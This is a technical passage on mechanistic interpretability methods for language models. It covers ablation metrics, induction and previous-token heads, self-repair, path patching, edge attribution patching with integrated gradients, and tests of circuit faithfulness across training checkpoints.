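Ablating Huang's five chosen heads raised the model's loss by an average of 0.41 nats per head, compared with 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. Relative to random heads, the chosen heads mattered somewhat more for copying than for arithmetic (*p* = 0.08), but this difference was weaker in a larger run (*p* = 0.27), so their effect was not clearly specific to copying.

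### Loss, accuracy and target logit

The three measures can give very different results for the same ablation. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) removed groups of heads whose attention tended to sharpen on the same inputs, and compared each group with five random control groups. As before, *z* compares the chosen heads with the controls, in standard deviations.

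| Test | Change in loss | Same, controls | Loss *z* | Accuracy | Change in target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, random tokens | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | +1.8 | 1.0% → 0.25% | −1.6 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | +36.4 | 27.8% → 10.4% | −4.9 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | +1.95 | 27.9% → 21.1% | −3.0 |

The two OLMo ablations raised the loss by similar amounts, but one *z*-score is 20 times the other. The difference in *z*-scores comes almost entirely from the controls, which happened to have very similar effects to one another on natural text. A *z*-score that grows during training could mean that the controls' effects became more alike while the heads' importance stayed the same. Plotting the raw change in loss beside the *z*-score would show whether this happened.

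In Pythia 1B, ablating the heads lowered the target logit by 3.0 but raised the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the right token, by only 0.05. Xu attributes the gap to later layers reconstructing much of what the removed heads had contributed. A simpler explanation is that the other logits fell too. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so lowering all of them by 3 changes no probability. Accuracy dropped by nearly seven points, so the ablation did some harm, but less than the fall in the target logit suggests.

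Xu recommends the target logit as the main measure. The logit difference or the log-probability of the right answer seems safer, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the target logit but neither of these.

The sign of the effect also needs checking. In OLMoE, removing a group of 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 nats on the inputs Xu had used to find them, a change 5.6 standard deviations from the controls. Ranking groups by the absolute value of *z* would have put these heads near the top, even though removing them improved predictions.

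### Floor effects at early checkpoints

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. Accuracies in Xu's first OLMo test were also near zero. On 2,000 sequences, 1.0% is 20 correct answers and 0.25% is five.

Log-probability still varies when accuracy is stuck at zero, but using it doesn't remove the problem. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. If an early checkpoint has a loss of 10.6 on a task, its heads together have lowered the loss by only about 0.2 nats, so an ablation that barely changes the loss gives little evidence of whether a head has started to form.

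Percentages are even less reliable at this stage. Wang measures induction by the repetition gain, which is the loss on a block of 128 random tokens minus the loss on an exact repeat of that block. The effect of an ablation is the share of the gain it destroys:

share destroyed = 1 − (gain after ablation / original gain)

Suppose ablating a head lowers the gain by 0.1 nats at every checkpoint. That is half the gain at an early checkpoint with only 0.2 nats, but less than 1% of the 12.4 nats that GPT-2 small has at the end of training. A plot of percentages would make the head look important early in training and unimportant later, even though its effect in nats stayed the same.

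The gain can also be large in a model that copies poorly. Pythia-160m has a gain of 17.2 nats, more than GPT-2 small, but its loss on the repeated block is 7.3 nats, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 small. Its gain is large because its loss on the first block is 24.6 nats, far worse than uniform guessing. Reporting both losses at every checkpoint avoids mistaking a large gain for good copying.

A checkpoint with random weights is useful for checking the whole procedure, because removing any group of heads there should have the same effect as removing a random group. Xu found no significant effect at step 1 of Pythia 1B. This check needs care in Pythia-2.8B. Wang found that the public repository's entries for step 0 and step 16,000 contain the finished model's weights, so a researcher who used that step 0 would find working induction heads in a supposedly untrained model.

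### Zero ablation and mean ablation

A head's output usually has a part that is nearly constant across inputs and a part that varies. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation keeps the constant part. Later layers have adjusted to the constant part during training, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to the information the head carries.

Wang's version replaces each head's output, just before the output projection, with its average over all prompts and positions. This removes any dependence on position as well as on the prompt, which is appropriate for a test of induction. Averaging separately at each position would preserve some positional information.

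The average that replaces a head's output has to come from the checkpoint under test. The finished model's average would give the checkpoint's later layers a vector they had never received. The average and the test should also use the same kind of text, as they do in Wang's experiments.

The choice between mean and zero ablation matters most for attention sinks. A head that always attends to the first token writes almost the same output every time, so mean ablation should change very little, while zero ablation removes that output. If the two give different results for such a head, later layers probably rely on its constant output.

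### Removing the top five induction heads

Wang mean-ablated the five heads with the strongest induction pattern in each of six models. This eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the repetition gain, depending on the model. Wang also used the weights alone to estimate which heads can pass information to each other, grouped the heads into communities on that basis, and removed the community that held most of the top five.

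| Model | Top five heads | Community without them | Whole community | Layer-matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% (30 heads) | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% (184) | 20.3% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% (32) | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% (25) | 27.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% (443) | 90.5% |

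Two of these rows offer little evidence about the communities. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads did nearly as much damage as ablating the chosen heads. In Pythia-2.8B, the community was so large that half of each layer-matched control had to come from the community itself, though ablating random groups from outside it destroyed only 2.9%.

The top five heads matter more than their low percentages suggest. In GPT-2 medium, ablating them raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) fell from about 82% to 54%. That increase of 0.42 nats is only a small part of a 12-nat gain, so percentages of the gain understate the damage when copying is almost perfect.

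Wang attributes the rest to redundancy, with other heads compensating for the missing ones. There may also be more than five induction heads. Removing the top 10, 20 and 40 would help to separate these explanations. If the sixth to twentieth heads have clear induction patterns and removing each one does some further damage, induction was spread over many heads from the start and the cutoff of five was arbitrary. The later heads are backups if they score poorly on induction in the intact model but matter once the top five are removed.

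An ablation screen at each checkpoint should select heads by a fixed score threshold instead of taking a fixed number of heads. Otherwise the measured effect of ablating the top five heads will shrink as more induction heads form, even if each head works as well as before.

### Apparent self-repair

Several studies have found that when a researcher removes an important component, downstream components change their output and partly compensate, which researchers call self-repair. It looks as if removing the component triggers a replacement.

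In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nothing switches on to compensate when a head is removed. Suppose head X adds 4 to a logit difference, and a later component Y responds to X's signal by subtracting 1.5, so that together they add 2.5. Removing X also removes the signal that causes Y's subtraction, so the logit difference falls by only 2.5. Y's contribution rises by 1.5 because Y is no longer opposing X, though it can look as if Y is filling the gap. Ahmad and colleagues call a component like Y a counterweight.

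Their test varies the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact, and asked four instruction-tuned models for a verdict. If a component has activation *a* on one statement and *a′* on its partner, setting it to a value *v* gives a dose of

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a′* − *a*), where *m* = (*a* + *a′*)/2

A dose of +1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 gives the component its value on the opposite statement. A backup that switches on only after damage should respond suddenly at some dose, while a counterweight should respond linearly.

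Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream directions, which are small units within heads and MLPs that each write one fixed vector. In 68 of them, the response was linear in the dose; 52 of these opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the response at +0.5 and −0.5 fairly well. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

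This is good evidence that some self-repair reflects opposition between components that was already present before the ablation. The evidence is weaker for self-repair in general, since most of it comes from a single true-or-false task in fully trained models. Nobody has yet shown that such opposition explains the overlap between induction heads.

The dose formula also shows that ordinary ablation gives inconsistent doses. If a component has activation 5 on one statement and 3 on its partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on the first statement, four times as far from neutral as the partner's signal. On the second statement, it gives a dose of +4, which strengthens the original signal. If the activations are 1 and −1 instead, zero is exactly neutral. Mean ablation is usually closer to neutral on average, but its dose also varies from pair to pair.

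Activations change during training, so zeroing the same head at two checkpoints can be two quite different interventions. A component that counteracts the head could also form long after the head does, which would shrink the head's ablation effect even though its own output hadn't changed. Measuring the head's direct contribution to the logits at the same checkpoints would help detect this.

### Patterns without function, and function without patterns

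Xu tested whether attention patterns appear at the same time as the functions they suggest. Xu selected heads that were sinks or previous-token heads in the finished models, then scored and ablated those same heads at early checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Final role | Selectivity | Loss *z* | Accuracy *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, step 256 | Sink | 1.0 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| Pythia 1B, step 512 | Previous-token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
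| Pythia 1B, step 1,000 | Sink | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| Pythia 1B, step 3,000 | Sink | 8.7 | +3.5 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 1B, step 1,000 | Sink | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, step 5,000 | Sink | 4.6 | +2.4 | −8.4 |
| OLMoE, step 200,000 | Sink | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

At step 512, Pythia's previous-token heads already had a clear attention pattern, but removing them lowered the loss. In OLMo at step 1,000, the heads that later became attention sinks paid less attention to the first token than to a typical position, yet removing them cut accuracy by 6.1 times the standard deviation of the controls. Xu concludes that a head's attention pattern and its function are separate, and that either can develop first.

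Two things may explain the Pythia result. The previous-token pattern was real but not especially sharp, since a selectivity of 74 corresponds to about 22% of a head's attention in a 256-token text. More importantly, induction heads had barely begun to form, and the strongest one in Pythia 1B had a selectivity of only 3.9 at this checkpoint. The previous-token heads may have been writing information that no later head yet used, as expected if they form before induction heads. Removing the same heads again at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 would test this, since the damage should grow as induction heads appear.

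The claim that the sinks' function came before their pattern is much less secure. With only five controls, 6.1 standard deviations is far weaker evidence than it sounds. If the effects of random groups follow a normal distribution, the right comparison is

*t* = *z* / √(1 + 1/*n*), with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom

For *n* = 5, this gives *t* = 5.6 and a *p*-value of about 0.005, whereas a true six-sigma result would have a *p*-value of around one in a billion. The result is still unlikely to be chance. However, the loss hardly changed, and Xu reports these effects only in standard deviations, so the drop in accuracy may have been small.

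The size of the group is also unclear. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu counted 202 sinks among OLMo 1B's 256 heads at the end of training. That leaves only 54 heads for a control group of equal size with no overlap, so this test must have used only some of the sinks. Xu's general procedure matches controls by number but not by layer. No head in the first two layers ever became a sink, so controls drawn from the remaining heads would include too many from those layers.

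Choosing heads by their final role causes the biggest problem. The ablation shows that these heads were useful for something at step 1,000, but they can't have been working as sinks when they gave the first token little attention. They may well have had another function that they later lost, as three heads in Pythia 1B did when they turned from induction heads into sinks. If so, their function at step 1,000 already had an attention pattern, but Xu was measuring a different one.

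The late OLMoE result has another possible cause. Xu zeroed the heads, which removes any constant output that later layers rely on, and acknowledges that zeroing can exaggerate a head's importance. These heads were strong sinks by step 200,000, so removing such output could account for some of the lost accuracy.

A better test would score the future sinks for every known pattern at step 1,000, then separately mean-ablate the heads that show none of them, with at least 19 layer-matched controls. If accuracy still fell clearly, the model would be using heads whose role none of the scores captures.

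### The previous-token heads that induction needs

The prefix-matching score identifies the later head of the induction circuit but misses the heads that supply it with information. In Wang's GPT-2 small experiment, ablating the 25 community heads outside the top five induction heads eliminated 72.9% of the repetition gain, more than ablating the top five did.

One of the 25 is L4H11, a previous-token head. Judging by the weights, it is the strongest source for the keys of all five induction heads, but removing it alone destroyed only 1.9% of the gain. Removing the other 24 heads destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed far more than the sum of these two losses, so either L4H11 or the other 24 could apparently supply most of what induction needed.

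Xu found a similar pattern in a 124-million-parameter model. Removing any of three induction heads cut accuracy by 5 to 10 points from a baseline of 16.1%, while removing any of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most one point. So a harmless single-head ablation is poor evidence that induction doesn't depend on previous-token heads. Previous-token heads also may not account for the whole 72.9%, because at least two of the other 24 heads in GPT-2 small are known instead for copying the right name in the IOI task. A more direct test would be to remove every head whose previous-token score exceeds a threshold and compare the result with removing control heads from the same layers.

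Researchers can also test the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads without relying on the model's answers. They remove the previous-token heads and recompute the induction heads' prefix-matching scores. The scores should drop if the induction heads use information about the preceding token to find the right position. This test helps in interpreting training curves, because an induction head's score can fall without any change in its own weights if its keys no longer receive that information from an earlier head.

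Ranking heads by how much damage their ablation causes doesn't solve the problem either. In Huang's study, the five most important heads for copying in GPT-2 small were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. None of these is among the five heads with the strongest induction patterns in Wang's study, which are all in layers 5 to 7. The two studies used different prompts and kinds of ablation, but a likely reason for the mismatch is that many later components depend on the first layers, while other induction heads can partly compensate when one is removed. Ablation finds heads that the model needs, but attention scores are still needed to suggest what those heads do.

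### Heads that copy whole concepts

Some heads copy words in a way that prefix matching can't detect. Suppose the word "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", appeared earlier in a text and is about to appear again. An ordinary induction head attends to the earlier "w", because that token comes next. Feucht and colleagues found other heads, which they call concept induction heads, that attend to "wing", the word's last token, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning.

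To find them, the researchers adapted their patching test for copying by measuring the probability of the word's second token. A head that copies only the next token should have little effect on the one after it. They also scored each head's attention to the word's last token, and the two measures correlated at *r* = 0.44 in Llama-2-7b. A test on random tokens can't show what these heads do because it contains no words.

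Feucht and colleagues used ablation to distinguish the roles of ordinary induction heads and concept heads. They gave models a list of ten words followed by the start of a matching list, which could be a translation, a list of synonyms or an exact copy. In Llama-2-7b, removing the induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense tokens but left translation intact, while removing the concept heads harmed translation but left nonsense copying intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because either kind of head could do it.

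That last result shows why the choice of test text matters. A researcher who removed the ordinary induction heads and tested the model only on repeated English might conclude that those heads did nothing. With 32 of them removed, Llama-2-7b could still reproduce the meaning of a sentence, but it paraphrased text that the intact model copied word for word.

A head's score for copying single tokens can also fall because the head has switched to copying whole words. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads scored high for copying single tokens at earlier checkpoints and only later specialized in whole words. Their scores on random tokens alone would make them look as if they had stopped copying. The change was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, where ablation also separated token-copying heads from concept heads less cleanly. In models with clear concept heads, plotting attention to the end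 of the next word beside the prefix-matching score would distinguish a head that switched to whole words from one that stopped copying.

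## Rerunning path patching and edge attribution at each checkpoint

Ablating a head shows whether the model depends on it, but not which later components use its output. To follow a circuit through training, researchers must also measure the connections between its components. Path patching measures these connections one sending component at a time, while edge attribution patching estimates them all at once. Researchers can run both at every checkpoint, but the results are comparable only if the prompts, metric and selection rules stay the same.

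### Path patching on one prompt pair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to find the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Each test needs an original prompt and a changed one. Here the original is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the changed prompt uses three unrelated names: "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to".

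Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head S influences where a later head N attends from the last word. S is the sender, and N's query is the receiver.

1. Run the original prompt. Save every head's output and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", say 3.5.
2. Run the changed prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with S's output from the changed prompt, holding every other head at its saved original output. Let the MLPs and normalization steps recompute. Save the query that N would compute.
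4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only N's query with the saved one. Let everything after N recompute and record the new logit difference, say 2.9.

The effect of the path from S to N's query is 2.9 − 3.5 = −0.6. Wang and colleagues averaged such effects over more than 200 prompt pairs. The receiver can also be a key, a value, several heads at once or the final residual stream. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the test measures the sender's direct effect on the logits.

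Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 stops the change in S from reaching N through a third head. Step 3 still recomputes the MLPs, so the measurement includes routes from S through an MLP to N. Freezing the MLPs too would measure only the direct path from S to N, and switching between the two methods partway through a series of checkpoints would add a jump to the curve that training didn't cause.

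Freezing the heads also keeps backup heads from hiding a direct effect. When Wang and colleagues removed all three of the main heads that copy the right name, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. Path patching to the logits, which freezes the backup heads, still gave each of the three a large effect.

### Working backward from the output

One round of path patching finds the heads that feed a chosen set of receivers. Those heads then become the receivers for the next round. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit in four rounds:

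| Receivers | Heads with a large effect | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Name movers, which copy the right name |
| Final residual stream | L10H7, L11H10 | Negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit |
| Name movers' queries | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name |
| S-inhibition heads' values | L0H1, L3H0, L5H5, L6H9 | Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, which signal the repetition |
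| Induction heads' keys | L2H2, L4H11 | Previous-token heads |

After each round, they looked at the new heads' attention patterns and ran further tests to work out each head's role. L4H11 is the previous-token head that hardly mattered when removed alone in the ablation experiments on repeated text.

At each new checkpoint, the researcher has to start path patching again from the output, because other heads may now be doing the copying. Mistakes in one round affect the next. If a weak name mover falls just below the cutoff at one checkpoint, the next round has different receivers, and the results for the S-inhibition heads can change even though those heads behave as before. Running the later rounds twice, once with the current receivers and once with the previous checkpoint's, would show whether a change comes from the choice of receivers or from the S-inhibition heads themselves.

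Path patching can also test a whole explanation at once. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer model without MLPs. They kept the original text only on the paths that the account requires, and fed unrelated text into all the other paths to the two induction heads. A score of 0% is as bad as scrambling everything that passes through the induction heads, and 100% means the same loss as the full model on every example. The standard account scored 28%, and adding routes through other first-layer heads raised the score to 49%.

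Induction heads do use information from previous-token heads, but this path can supply a fairly small part of what they use. A study that tracks only this path could miss changes in the others.

### The path-importance ratio

Raw path effects are hard to compare across checkpoints because the logit difference itself grows during training. Tigges and colleagues therefore use a ratio:

path importance = effect of the named heads on the receivers / effect of all heads on the same receivers

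They measure both effects by the change in logit difference and compute one ratio for each step of the IOI circuit. The first ratio covers the direct effect of the name movers and copy-suppression heads on the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the logits of names that are already likely. The others cover the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers and the effect of the induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition heads.

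In the invented examples below, two named heads and two other heads feed the same receivers. A negative effect means patching the head lowered the logit difference.

| Checkpoint | Named heads | Other heads | Ratio of absolute effects | Ratio of signed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | −1.5, −0.9 | −0.4, +0.2 | 2.4 / 3.0 = 80% | 2.4 / 2.6 = 92% |
| Late, strong opposing head | −1.5, −0.9 | −0.4, +2.4 | 2.4 / 5.2 = 46% | 2.4 / 0.4 = 600% |
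| Early | −0.03, −0.01 | −0.01, +0.04 | 0.04 / 0.09 = 44% | 0.04 / 0.01 = 400% |

The signed ratio becomes unreliable when positive and negative effects nearly cancel. In the early example, changing the last effect from +0.04 to +0.06 would change the ratio from 400% to −400%. Tigges and colleagues describe their totals as absolute effects. If this means they sum the heads' absolute effects, their ratios always lie between 0 and 100%.

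Summing absolute effects avoids impossible percentages, but it doesn't make the early ratio meaningful. If all four effects are noise, two named heads out of four will score about 50% on average. Noise also adds up across heads. Pythia-160m has 144 heads, and if each head's measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the 140 heads missing from the table add about 1.1 to the denominator. The late ratio would fall from 80% to 58%, and in a model with 1,024 heads it would fall to about 22%. It's worth reporting the numerator and denominator alongside every ratio, and omitting the ratio when the denominator is close to the noise.

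A large denominator can mislead too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues calculate their percentages by dividing the unexplained effect by the total effect and subtracting the result from one. They warn that if a model is usually right and confident, the changed input produces a huge loss, so even a poor explanation scores close to 100%. The score falls below zero when the explanation does worse than scrambling everything.

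Tigges and colleagues reclassify the heads at each checkpoint, so their ratio can stay level while one name mover replaces another. The ratio tests whether the same types of head still perform the task. A researcher can test whether the same individual heads still perform it by computing a second ratio with the heads fixed from an earlier checkpoint. The classification also makes high ratios somewhat more likely, because a head qualifies only if patching it lowers the logit difference.

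### Edge attribution patching as a first-order estimate

Path patching needs separate runs for every sender. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaced those runs with an estimate that covers every edge. The metric is M. For an edge from component *u* to a later component *v*, *z* is *u*'s output on the original prompt and *z′* is its output on the changed one.

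The input to *v* is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Patching this single edge therefore changes *v*'s input by exactly *z′* − *z*. For a small change, the effect on the metric is roughly the size of the change times the slope:

M(edge patched) − M(original) ≈ (*z′* − *z*) · (gradient of M at *v*'s input)

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the metric as linear near the original input. Suppose *u*'s output is just two numbers, (2.0, 1.0) on the original prompt and (0.5, 1.0) on the changed one, and the gradient at *v* is (0.8, −0.3). The score is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0 × (−0.3) = −1.2, so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.2.

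One forward pass on each prompt gives *z* and *z′* for every component, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives the gradient at every component's inputs. All edges leaving *u* use the same difference at *u*, and all edges entering *v* use the same gradient at *v*, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of edges.

An edge in this method is narrower than a path in Wang and colleagues' procedure, so the two methods can score the same pair of components differently without contradicting each other. If S affects N mainly through an MLP, path patching measures a large effect of S on N. Edge attribution patching treats the MLP as a separate component, so the effect appears on the edges from S to the MLP and from the MLP to N, and the direct edge from S to N may score close to zero.

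### A flat gradient and how EAP-IG repairs it

The slope at the original input can be zero even when patching would have a large effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The function *f* rises in a straight line from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the original input is 2 and the changed input is 0. Replacing 2 with 0 changes *f* by −1. But *f* is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the gradient-based estimate of the change is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0.

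Attention can saturate in a similar way. If a head already puts 99% of its weight on the right name, making the query slightly stronger or weaker has little effect, although replacing it altogether would have a larger one. Because attention often sharpens during training, the score of an edge into such a head could fall over time while the edge remains just as important.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address the problem with EAP-IG. They use Sundararajan and colleagues' method of integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line between the two inputs. With *e* and *e′* for the token embeddings (the initial vectors) of the original and changed prompts, and *m* steps along the line,

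EAP-IG score = (*z′* − *z*) · (1/*m*) × sum over *k* = 1, …, *m* of the gradient at *v* when the model's input is *e′* + (*k*/*m*)(*e* − *e′*)

For the one-variable function with five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the estimate is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. The table lists the estimates for other numbers of steps, using a gradient of 0 at the corner, as software usually does.

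| Where the gradient comes from | Average gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original input only | 0 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| 5 steps | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| 50 steps | 0.48 | −0.96 |
| The two end points | 0.50 | −1.00 |

The real effect is −1. The average of the two end points equals it here only because the function flattens halfway along the line.

In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that two steps gave poor circuits on one of the three tasks they tried, while three or more all gave similar results. They settled on five. Averaging the gradients at the two end points worked about as well as five steps on five of their six tasks, so this is a reasonable way to save computation over a long series of checkpoints.

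The gradient estimate can also be too large. If the inputs are swapped, so that the original is 0 and the changed input is 2, the gradient at the original is 1 and the estimate is 2, twice the real effect. Using five steps lowers the estimate to 1.2.

EAP-IG scores are still estimates. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients for a model's inputs add up to the exact difference between its outputs on the input and on the baseline. That guarantee doesn't apply to edges inside the model, because activations in later layers don't move in a straight line when the embeddings do. EAP-IG also shifts the whole input at once, while actual patching changes only one edge. The scores are therefore safer for ranking edges than for measuring effect sizes.

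### Turning edge scores into a circuit

The simplest rule is to sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top *k*, as Syed and colleagues did. Using absolute scores keeps edges that push the model away from the right answer, which belong in the circuit because they affect its output. *APP* (2025) notes that automatically found circuits can miss such components.

However, the top-scoring edges may not form a connected path. Suppose the edge from head B to head A scores 0.9 and the edge from A to the output scores 0.5, while the edge from head C to head D scores 1.0 and the edge from D to the output scores 0.1. The top two edges are C to D and B to A, and neither reaches the output. Hanna and colleagues delete components with no incoming or no outgoing edges, since these can't pass on any information from the prompt. Here, that would delete everything. This happened on subject-verb agreement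 in GPT-2 small, where pruning removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits found by plain edge attribution patching.

Their greedy search builds the circuit backward from the output instead:

```
circuit = {output}
repeat n times:
    look at all unused edges that lead into the circuit
    add the one with the largest absolute score
    add the component that this edge comes from
```

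In the example, it adds A's edge to the output, then B's edge to A, and continues towards the input. Every component it adds can reach the output, but some may lack an input, so the deletion step is still needed.

Tigges and colleagues' binary search for the smallest circuit that reaches 80% builds each candidate in this way. It is reliable only if a larger circuit never does worse, but adding a head that opposes the right answer can lower performance. If 200 edges keep 83%, 300 keep 74% and 400 keep 86%, a search that starts at 300 moves on to larger circuits and misses the one with 200. At the next checkpoint, a tiny change in the scores could lead the search to the smaller circuit, and the plot would show the circuit halving in size. Testing a few sizes below the one the search returns at each checkpoint would catch most of these cases.

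Syed and colleagues also suggest using edge attribution patching to discard most edges, then running ACDC, a slower method that patches the remaining edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. When they tried this on a task in a small four-layer model, it recovered a known circuit better than edge attribution patching alone. ACDC's extra passes are probably worth running only at a few checkpoints around a suspected change.

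### Testing a circuit by corrupting everything else

A high score for each edge doesn't guarantee that the edges work together. The faithfulness test runs the original prompt but replaces the signal on every edge outside the circuit with its value from the changed prompt. The input to each component *v* becomes

input to *v* = sum of *z* over edges in the circuit + sum of *z′* over edges outside it

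Here *z* is the sender's output in the current run, which may already be partly corrupted. The current run is equivalent to running the normal model on the original prompt if the circuit contains every edge, and on the changed prompt if it contains none.

Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale:

faithfulness = (*m* − *b′*) / (*b* − *b′*)

where *m* is the circuit's performance and *b* and *b′* are the full model's performance on the original and changed prompts. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.80 on their original IOI prompts and 0.03 on the changed ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 therefore has a faithfulness of 3.07/3.77, or 81%. A score above 100% is possible, and may mean that the circuit has left out heads that oppose the right answer.

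Faithfulness is worth testing even when a circuit contains the expected heads. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest edge-attribution circuit for IOI that included at least 90% of the components in the manually found circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. A circuit with nearly all the right components can still fail because it lacks a crucial edge between them.

As with ablation, the test prompts should differ from those used to find the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and 200 different ones to measure the effect of removing them.

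A faithful circuit may still leave out parts that the model uses. If a model has two identical circuits that each do the whole task, either one passes the faithfulness test alone, so the search could return one at one checkpoint and the other at the next. Wang and colleagues tested for such gaps by removing the same heads from their IOI circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two. With no heads removed, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. But removing some sets of heads made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, so even a careful manual analysis had missed something. Few later studies use this test, because the number of possible sets is enormous.

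Researchers comparing two checkpoints can also supplement Jaccard similarity with faithfulness, by testing the edges found at one checkpoint with the weights of the other. Hanna and colleagues ran a similar test between tasks. Their circuits for naming a word's category and for matching capitals to countries had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, counted by components. The word-category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the word-category task. Jaccard similarity can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. Between checkpoints, the transfer test would show whether the old connections still suffice after further training.

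### Settings that must stay the same

The prompt pairs matter most. Three studies of IOI changed the prompt in three ways:

| Source | Example of a changed prompt | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to" | Probably near 0, since neither name appears |
| Hanna and colleagues | "When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a drink to" | 0.03 in GPT-2 small |
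| Tigges and colleagues | "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Reversed |

These pairs test for slightly different things. The last prompt still repeats a name, so a head that only signals that some name has appeared twice writes much the same output on both prompts, and patching it has little effect. That head's output changes with either of the other two prompts.

The choice of changed prompts also affects what an 80% target means. GPT-2 small's logit difference on the original prompts is 3.80. If the changed prompts give 0.03, a circuit needs a logit difference of 3.05 to reach 80% on the normalized scale. If they exactly reverse the preference, to −3.80, it needs only 2.28. The effect is even larger on a task where GPT-2 small continues "The nurse said that" with "she" or "he". Hanna and colleagues report averages of 0.88 on the original prompts and −3.22 on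 the changed ones, so a circuit with 80% faithfulness could have a logit difference of 0.06, which is almost no preference. A methods section should therefore specify whether 80% refers to the normalized score or to a simple fraction of the original performance.

Another way to change a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* advises against this. Under noise, a duplicate-token head known to help GPT-2 small with IOI appeared to harm it, probably because the noisy vectors were unlike any the model had processed in training. Swapping one name for another avoids this problem, but both prompts must have the same number of tokens, or the program will subtract activations from mismatched positions. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that such pairs are easy to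 write for template tasks like IOI and much harder for natural text, which helps explain why most circuit studies use templates.

The metric has to stay fixed too. Suppose an early checkpoint gives "Mary" a probability of 0.02 and "John" 0.01, and a later one gives them 0.50 and 0.25. The logit difference is 0.69 both times, because Mary is twice as likely as John, but the probability difference grows from 0.01 to 0.25. The probability difference grows as the model becomes more confident that a name comes next, even if it gets no better at choosing between the names. Using probability can also miss heads that work against the correct name. With swapped names, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* detected both negative name movers in GPT-2 small using the logit difference but only one using probability.

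Some tasks have several right answers, such as the greater-than task, where the model can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with any later year. Tigges and colleagues score this task by the total probability of right answers minus that of wrong ones, because logits can't simply be added up. These scores shouldn't be plotted with scores from single-answer tasks without normalization.

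KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution moves from the normal one, so it suits any task. However, it doesn't work with plain edge attribution patching. On the original prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. EAP-IG can use it because the gradients at the blended inputs are nonzero.

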